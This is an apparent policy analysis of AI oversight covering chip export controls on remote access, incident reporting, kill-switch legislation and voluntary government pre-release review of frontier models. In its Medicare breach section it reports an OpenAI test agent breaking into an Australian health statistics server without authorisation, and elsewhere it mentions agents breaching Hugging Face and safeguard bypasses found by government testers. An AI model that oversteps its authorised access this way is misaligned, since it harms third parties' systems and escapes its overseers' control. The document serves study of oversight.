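Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries bought American chips and apparently sold computing time on them to customers in China. A new rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

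Suppose a supplier wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The rule adds a general licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The supplier must also ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. Wherever the data centre is, the supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't answer the supplier's questions, the supplier is presumed to know this.

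A data centre that starts serving such a customer above the limit after delivery must get its own authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the chip speed used earlier, 750 chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, but a little over four months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. The limit therefore makes training a frontier model on rented chips without a licence slow, but still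 allows a smaller, very capable model to be trained in much less time.

### Discretion and pressure

BIS will decide these applications case by case. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't state what factors BIS will consider, whereas applications to send chips to the United Arab Emirates start with a presumption of approval. A company can therefore follow the rule and still have little idea whether it will get a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

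BIS has also changed its interpretation of the older rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it that power. BIS now maintains that its rules have barred providing this service to Chinese companies since 2023. Unusually, BIS's announcement of the new rule (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

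Lobbying can affect enforcement as well as licences. Lau and colleagues relay a Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

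Many in Congress no longer trust the administration's discretion. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the best chips or using them remotely. A flat ban is harder to weaken by lobbying for individual customers, but it also prevents officials from approving a harmless sale.

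A licence for AI developers wouldn't have to work like an export licence. Export licensing is partly foreign policy, and the 2018 law behind it exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from most ordinary court review. Applicants who are refused a bank charter can challenge the decision in court, although judges usually defer to the regulator. If the law on AI licences required published standards, written reasons and court review, officials would find it harder to reward a friendly developer or punish a hostile one. Judging whether a company is well managed would still leave officials more room for favouritism than checking whether a model passed a test.

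### A careful company and a careless one

Suppose one developer has excellent security, skilled evaluators and managers who stop a training run when something looks wrong, but its newest model can help a novice make a dangerous virus if the novice finds the right prompt. A second developer keeps its weights on poorly secured servers and ignores alarms, but none of its ten models has done any harm so far.

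Under licensing alone, a careful company can release a dangerous model if its own staff don't find the problem. If their tests catch 80% of dangerous models, one in five is released. Adding a regulator's test that catches 80% of the models the company missed would reduce this to one in 25. If the regulator only repeats the company's tests, the figure stays at one in five. Requiring approval for each model therefore adds the most protection when the regulator's tests differ from the company's.

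If the regulator only approves models, the careless company may keep passing, because the regulator tests its models and not its servers. A record without disasters is little evidence that the company is careful. If each model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten models without one.

A licensing regulator could act on a developer's bad security before anything went wrong, though regulators often find this hard. In 2001 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio so that the operator could check it for cracks. The operator objected, and the agency let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31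 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

The regulator could give its warnings consequences by using the results of the examination to decide how closely it reviews each model. The careful company could release routine updates under its licence, but it would need approval for a model much more capable than its last one, since good management doesn't reveal what a new model can do. The careless company would need approval for every update and would get permission to train a larger model only after it had secured its servers.

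## Monitoring and withdrawal after release

An approved model from a careful developer can still be harmful, because some faults appear only after millions of people have used it. Drug regulators have the same problem, so the FDA keeps collecting evidence about a drug for as long as companies sell it.

### How the FDA monitors a drug

A patient who faints after taking the blood pressure pill can report it to the FDA, and so can the doctor. Reporting is voluntary for them but mandatory for the company, which must tell the agency within 15 days if it hears of a serious reaction that isn't on the label. The company sends in less urgent reports at regular intervals. The FDA keeps all of these reports in a database and looks for drugs with more reports of a reaction, such as liver failure, than it would expect.

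Most side effects are never reported to the database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that doctors and patients typically failed to report about 94% of adverse reactions. The database also can't show how common a reaction is, because nobody files a report when a drug causes no trouble. To estimate a rate, the FDA searches insurance claims and health records through Sentinel, a system created in response to a 2007 law. An analyst can compare the number of strokes among patients who filled a prescription for the pill with the number among similar patients on an older drug.

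If the FDA finds a problem, it can require the company to run another study or change the label, or it can restrict who gets the drug. Thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey kept off the American market in the 1960s, has been legal there since 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

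The FDA's last resort is to withdraw a drug's approval. It normally has to offer the company a hearing first, so dangerous drugs usually leave the market because the company agrees to pull them.

### Vioxx, signal by signal

Merck's painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before the company withdrew it.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **May 1999** | Merck's trials had not settled whether the drug affected the heart | The FDA approved it |
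| **March 2000** | In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, those on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller | Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart |
| **February 2001** | The FDA's outside advisers examined the trial | They recommended telling doctors about the result |
| **April 2002** | No major new finding | The FDA and Merck agreed on a label that mentioned the heart attacks |
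| **August 2004** | Health records of 1.4 million people suggested that high doses roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease | Merck disputed the study |
| **September 2004** | A trial of about 2,600 patients found twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on a placebo | Merck withdrew the drug |

Voluntary reports did little to expose the heart attack risk of the painkiller Vioxx. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to blame the drug. A trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon settled the dispute over the risk.

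Merck could defend its naproxen theory for years because the 2000 trial had no placebo group. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2004 and concluded that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000. At the time, the FDA couldn't order a company to run a new safety trial of a drug already on sale or to change the drug's label. Congress gave it both powers in 2007.

Regulators can require studies, but companies don't always finish them. Companies promised 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had neither finished nor submitted 51 of them (60%). Some of those may have been long trials that were still on schedule, but Carpenter and Ezell add that companies never start many of the trials they owe after approval.

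### The same tools for AI

The FDA's database has already served as a model for AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, called for a similar reporting system. Each of the FDA's other tools also has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Drug tool | Closest counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary reports** | Reports from users and from people an AI system has harmed | No counterpart to the doctor who recognises a side effect |
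| **Compulsory reports** | Incident reports from developers and deployers | No common definition of an incident |
| **Searches of health records** | Searches of chat logs and records of what agents did | The developer holds the records and the count of uses |
| **Follow-up studies** | New evaluations of a model already on sale | The next model may arrive before the results |
| **Restricted distribution** | Access only for customers whose identity the developer has checked | Doesn't work once the weights are public |
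| **Label changes** | Stronger filters or new limits on use | Deployers may not notice the change |
| **Withdrawal** | Switching the model off | Nobody can recall copies of the weights |

The lack of a common definition matters most at the start, because companies will report different things. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers didn't intend. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, included behaviour that doesn't look like a security breach but could warn of later dangers. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company discussed the incident behind the statement only after Reuters reported it.

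The definition of an incident can also be too broad. NTIA calls the FDA's database "exemplary" but warns that a badly managed AI version could suffer from over-reporting. If every wrong answer counted as an incident, a single chatbot could generate more reports than the agency could review. NTIA also mentions the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, to which pilots send accounts of near misses. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar promise might persuade engineers at AI companies to report near misses that their employers would prefer not to report.

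Even with good reports, a regulator needs to know how often people use each model. Suppose it receives 40 reports of dangerous medical advice from 400 million conversations with one model, and 10 reports from 20 million conversations with another. The second model has fewer reports, but its rate is five times as high, at 0.5 per million conversations compared with 0.1. Developers can count the conversations on their own servers, so a law could require them to supply the figure, but nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

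The regulator also has to link the harm to one version of a model. For a drug, pharmacy records show what the patient received, and the packaging carries a batch number. But a hospital whose AI tool gets a dose wrong may know only the name of the tool's seller. The mistake could come from the underlying model, a recent update by the developer, or the deployer's instructions. The simplest remedy is to require developers and deployers to record the exact version and settings behind each answer, and to keep those records long enough for an investigation.

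After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI recently began something like a Sentinel search of its own old records to find other cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to review some 50 petabytes of data, and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Developers can therefore search at this scale, but OpenAI chose when to start and what to look for.

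### What the states require

California has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. The table compares these two laws with the AI Kill Switch Act, the federal bill on shutting down AI systems.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if they have over $500 million in revenue | Sellers of systems that took over $100 million of computing and earned them $500 million the year before |
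| **What counts** | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, or a model that resists shutdown, hides from monitoring or escapes control |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **If lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | No shorter deadline |
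| **Who gets the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Department of Homeland Security |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has gaps in its reporting rules and penalties. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone dies or is injured, and by then it may be too late to do much about the copies. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers theft that leads to property damage. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For any of these companies, a $1 million fine is less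 than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California's system lets members of the public report incidents, but the state only has to review reports from developers. The system exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details, but it may also prevent a hospital from learning that the model it uses caused an incident elsewhere.

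The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated away the ban and most of the fines before signing the law in December.

Incident reports depend on a developer noticing a problem and admitting it, and an outside auditor might find what the developer missed. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state recognise private bodies that certify developers, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state. But an auditor who visits once a year arrives, on average, six months after any given incident. Yearly audits are therefore better for checking whether a developer keeps proper records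 and searches them than for catching a breach in time to limit the damage.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run its commands without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file.

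OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". But the government hadn't noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before telling Australia. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he apologised and said the company had learnt that it was better to share even partial information.

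OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September to a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that the investigation would also cover why government systems had not detected the breach.

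The American rules would probably not have produced a faster warning. SB 53 was already in force, but the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and although the agent got around a website's controls, nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had counted, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. New York's definition is much the same, so the breach would probably not have counted there either. If it had, and the 72 hours ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August.

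The Kill Switch Act comes closer to covering the breach, because it counts some incidents in which no one is hurt. One of its categories is a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. But OpenAI intended the agent to find out about medical spending and objected only to its method. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI says the breach occurred during an evaluation. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is similarly difficult to apply to unreleased prototypes.

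None of these reports would have gone to Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, which made up most of the delay. A better rule would require developers to search their agents' records within days of a test, report any unauthorised access to someone else's system, and send a first notice to the victim as well as the regulator. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

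### Switching a model off

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it much faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. It can also take smaller steps, such as blocking one customer, removing a dangerous tool or going back to an earlier version. Customers bear most of the disruption. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model may have no replacement ready when the developer switches it off.

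The Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut a system down on demand. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system or moving essential services to an older version.

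After a covered incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to act, but would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

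A daily fine of $20 million for defying an order would be a much lighter penalty for a giant company than for a smaller one. It is almost 15 times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but only about 15% of the daily income of one that earns $50 billion a year. If a giant company thought a shutdown would drive its customers to a competitor for good, it might prefer to pay the fine while it fought the order in court.

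The emergency power also starts late, because the secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had already occurred. If government testers found that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a virus, nobody would yet have died, and the finding alone wouldn't meet the bill's definition of an incident.

The exclusion for testing would apparently cover an exact repeat of the Hugging Face breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a developer that had to report every instance would be punished for testing thoroughly. But the bill could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Drug law doesn't exempt trials from reporting. A company must tell the FDA within 15 days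 about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused in a trial, or within 7 days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A shutdown order cannot recall an open-weight model. The developer can take down the files, and a government can tell cloud companies and hosting sites to remove their copies. Honest businesses would mostly comply, and if 95% of the model's use ran through them, the order would stop most of the accidental harm. But the people who keep using the model on their own computers are likely to include most of those who want it for an attack. These users don't send anyone incident reports, and they can remove any safeguards the model had.

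### Could monitoring replace a gate?

The case for relying on monitoring is stronger for AI than for drugs. Testers will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses, but a chatbot with a billion uses a day would produce about 1,000 such failures on its first day. Even if people reported only 6% of them, as with drug reactions, the regulator would have about 60 reports by the next morning. The developer could switch the model off that afternoon, and users would not have had to wait for a review that might have missed the fault anyway. A developer could reduce the harm further by releasing the model to a small share of its users first.

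Monitoring and withdrawal after release work when users can recognise the harm, someone reports it, and withdrawing the model stops the damage. A chatbot that gives wrong doses might meet all three conditions. A model that helps someone make a virus meets none of them. The person it helps won't report it, and switching off the model afterwards doesn't remove the virus. A cyberattack on a power grid can also be over before anyone has worked out which model was involved.

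The Medicare breach shows that a developer can be slow to detect an intrusion even when it hosts the model responsible. OpenAI had the agent's complete records but took nearly eight weeks to find the intrusion, and a more destructive agent could have done far more damage in that time. OpenAI now says it monitors training more closely. Better monitoring would shorten the delay, but only if alerts reach someone who will act on them.

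NTIA recommends considering both review before sale and reporting afterwards, at least for high-risk AI. The right balance between the two depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If a company keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it can offer close monitoring and a quick shutdown in return for a shorter review. It can't offer either once the weights are published, so a regulator has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before a company publishes them.

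## How developers and governments review models together

Drug companies usually talk to the FDA for years before they apply for approval. American AI developers now also show new models to the government before release. No federal law requires them to get the government's consent to release a model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models and asked OpenAI to hold back one.

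### What a drug company settles in advance

The maker of the blood pressure pill can ask to meet the FDA before its first human trial, after Phase 2 and again before it applies for approval. Before each meeting, it sends questions such as whether a 12-week trial is long enough. The agency aims to hold these meetings within about two months of the request and sends the company official minutes afterwards.

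For a Phase 3 trial, the company can also ask for a special protocol assessment. It submits the full plan for the trial, and the FDA has 45 days to comment. If the two sides agree in writing, the FDA can't later reject the design unless an important scientific problem emerges after the trial has started. In 2013, for example, the FDA cancelled its agreement with Amarin, which makes a fish-oil drug, because other trials had raised doubts about whether lowering triglycerides, a blood fat, prevents heart attacks. Still, a company with an agreement knows fairly well what it has to show. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, firms and regulators both do better when the regulator commits to a standard like this.

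Much of this stays secret at first. The FDA may not reveal a company's trade secrets, and it usually won't confirm that a company has filed an IND. Ingredient suppliers can keep their processes secret from drug companies by using master files, like the one the FDA has suggested for AI models. But after approving a new drug, the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports with the trade secrets removed, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

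### Testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give CAISI's testers access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, also tests models by voluntary arrangement.

Testers normally use a model through an interface without receiving its weights, but they may see much more than a customer does. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the British testers prototypes with some safeguards removed and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In the same year, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take over the agent's session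 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Neither institute can stop a release. In the autumn of 2024, both tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out, and the American testers got past its safeguards in most cases. The decision was still entirely Anthropic's, and it released the model. That may have been sensible, since other models had the same weakness. The institutes published their findings four weeks after the release.

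The developer also largely controls how much time the testers get. If it hands over a model a week before launch, it can truthfully say that the government tested the model, even if the testers had time for only a few quick checks.

### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic alarmed officials by announcing Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In May Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the government should vet AI models before release as it vets drugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House postponed signing a later draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the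 ceremony.

That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the process. The National Security Agency leads work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the agency's director decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer, since the 30 days end when the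 partners get access.

The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological viruses would not qualify. None of these steps lets the government refuse a release, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an official fact sheet, repeats the point.

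OpenAI said within days that it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Claude Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before launch, the company's staff worked with the US government, the UK AISI and private testers to attack these safeguards for thousands of hours, and that no one found a method that broadly defeated them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials did not object when Anthropic announced the planned release.

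On 12 June, after the launch, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to block every foreign national, including its own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Read literally, the directive also barred the British testers who had helped check Fable 5.

Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traces the method to Amazon. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a workaround.

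Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. A bypass of Fable's safeguards could also matter more than a similar one on a weaker model, because it might expose abilities close to Mythos's.

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter to the company. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for the models, but it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases.

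The suspension was based on information about a model already on sale, not on testing before release. Commerce acted under a separate law, not the June order, whose review framework didn't exist yet. Government review did play a part in Fable's return, because Commerce lifted the controls only after examining the model.

Cooperating also gave Anthropic little protection in this episode. It had spent weeks working with the government and still lost its product in an evening, whereas a drug company can normally ask for a hearing before it loses an approval.

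### Two weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on 26 June. After showing its plans to the government, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners. There were about 20, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were. But in a memo to staff, reported by The Decoder, Sam Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Two White House offices had pushed for the staged release, and Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Because the memo was internal, it is probably a better guide than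 the announcement to what OpenAI thought it had to do.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. The government's request had delayed the full launch by 13 days. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

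Legally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, and it had offered to cooperate a week before the action against Anthropic. But it had agreed only to let the government examine its models, which is much less than letting the government choose its customers. By late June it had also seen a competitor lose two models overnight, so refusing would have looked risky.

### An unpublished framework and a one-page accord

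On 3 July, while most customers were still waiting for GPT-5.6 Sol, the departing White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a central agency requiring "a team of lawyers" before a release would slow things down. Nobody had created such an agency, but developers were waiting for officials anyway.

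The administration finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. It still had not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). A start-up that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for the review without reading the framework.

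The White House did publish its next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the companies promised internal controls on risks such as hacking and biological weapons, a team to check that the controls work, audits by an outside firm, and reviews by their boards. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force.

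Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the first documents that gave the force power to enforce the accord. One of the force's leaders, Scott Kupor, has since suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

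CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the force and the companies agreed on when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company should hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have only a month to find problems before that review. The companies also choose their auditors, so the auditors have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

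### Is approval now required?

In their 4 December article, Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The table compares the FDA's process with the two steps the administration took in June.

| | FDA and a new drug | Review of GPT-5.6 Sol | Directive on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
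| **Statute** | The law forbids sale without approval | None requires consent, and the June order disclaims any such requirement | Export control law |
| **Published standard** | Safety, and effectiveness in well-controlled trials, with detailed guidance | None, and the benchmark is classified | None for when a flaw in the safeguards justifies a ban |
| **Deadline** | 60 days to accept the file, then usually 6 to 10 months | None for public release, which came 13 days late | None announced, and the controls lasted 18 days |
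| **Reasons given** | A letter to the company after a refusal, published reviews after an approval | None published | No details in the letter, and some evidence given verbally |
| **Appeal** | A hearing, then a federal court | No formal decision to appeal against | Talks with Commerce, with most ordinary court review excluded |

Hashim and colleagues' description fairly captures how officials behaved in June and July, but it would be wrong as a statement of law. A developer that released a model without asking would not break the June order, though it would risk Commerce using export controls afterwards. Nobody outside the government knows what would trigger that. A later section examines whether export control powers extend this far.

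The description also rests mainly on evidence from two companies over a few weeks, which isn't enough to show that developers now wait for approval before releasing every new frontier model.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, goes further than Hashim and colleagues. It argues that the export controls, the restricted preview and the secret framework together amount to licensing. It concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to a president doing this alone, without rules from Congress.

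The gap in the second row of the table is probably the most serious. The FDA can refuse a drug, but a drug company can read the standard and design its trials to meet it. Anthropic couldn't design Fable to meet a standard because nobody had written one. It argues that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks today, and that releases of new frontier models would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

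### What the developers ask for

Both companies object to how the government intervened, but neither wants it to stop testing models. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers". OpenAI said the process it went through should not become "the long-term default" and asked for a repeatable one. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules. Its tone has changed considerably since 2025, when Altman opposed an approval requirement, though mandatory rules need not include such a requirement.

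Anthropic had already proposed a framework in June, with the thresholds for computing power, AI revenue and research spending described earlier. In its statement on the Fable directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its later draft bill would give that decision to a judge.

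Developers planning a launch would rather meet a known requirement than wait for a phone call from a cabinet secretary. They would also prefer a requirement they can already meet, so their support for a law in general is weak evidence of how strict a law they would accept.

### The case for keeping review voluntary

A voluntary process can start quickly. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in 60 days, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The reviews can be quick too. In the earlier worked example, a month's delay reduced a model's total benefit from 10 to 9, so the 13-day review of GPT-5.6 Sol would reduce it by about 0.4. But part of this speed comes from leaving out evidence that takes longer to gather. The Hong trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, so no reviewer could repeat it in 13 days or even 30.

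Secrecy also has uses. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments might learn which weaknesses the agency knows about. Developers may also hand over unreleased models more readily if they trust that competitors won't learn the details.

The government also needs expertise that is easiest to get from the companies, and the companies can learn from the government. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent went well because its testers knew about attacks and OpenAI's engineers could fix the product immediately. A developer facing a possible veto might share less with the government. The NSA is a more awkward partner than CAISI. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

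### The case against

Without agreed consequences, test results may have little bearing on whether a model stays available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed on sale after its safeguards did badly in government tests in 2024. Officials forced Fable offline even though its safeguards, by Anthropic's account, did well. The two cases aren't entirely comparable, because Fable could do far more damage if its safeguards failed, but nobody could have predicted either outcome from a published rule.

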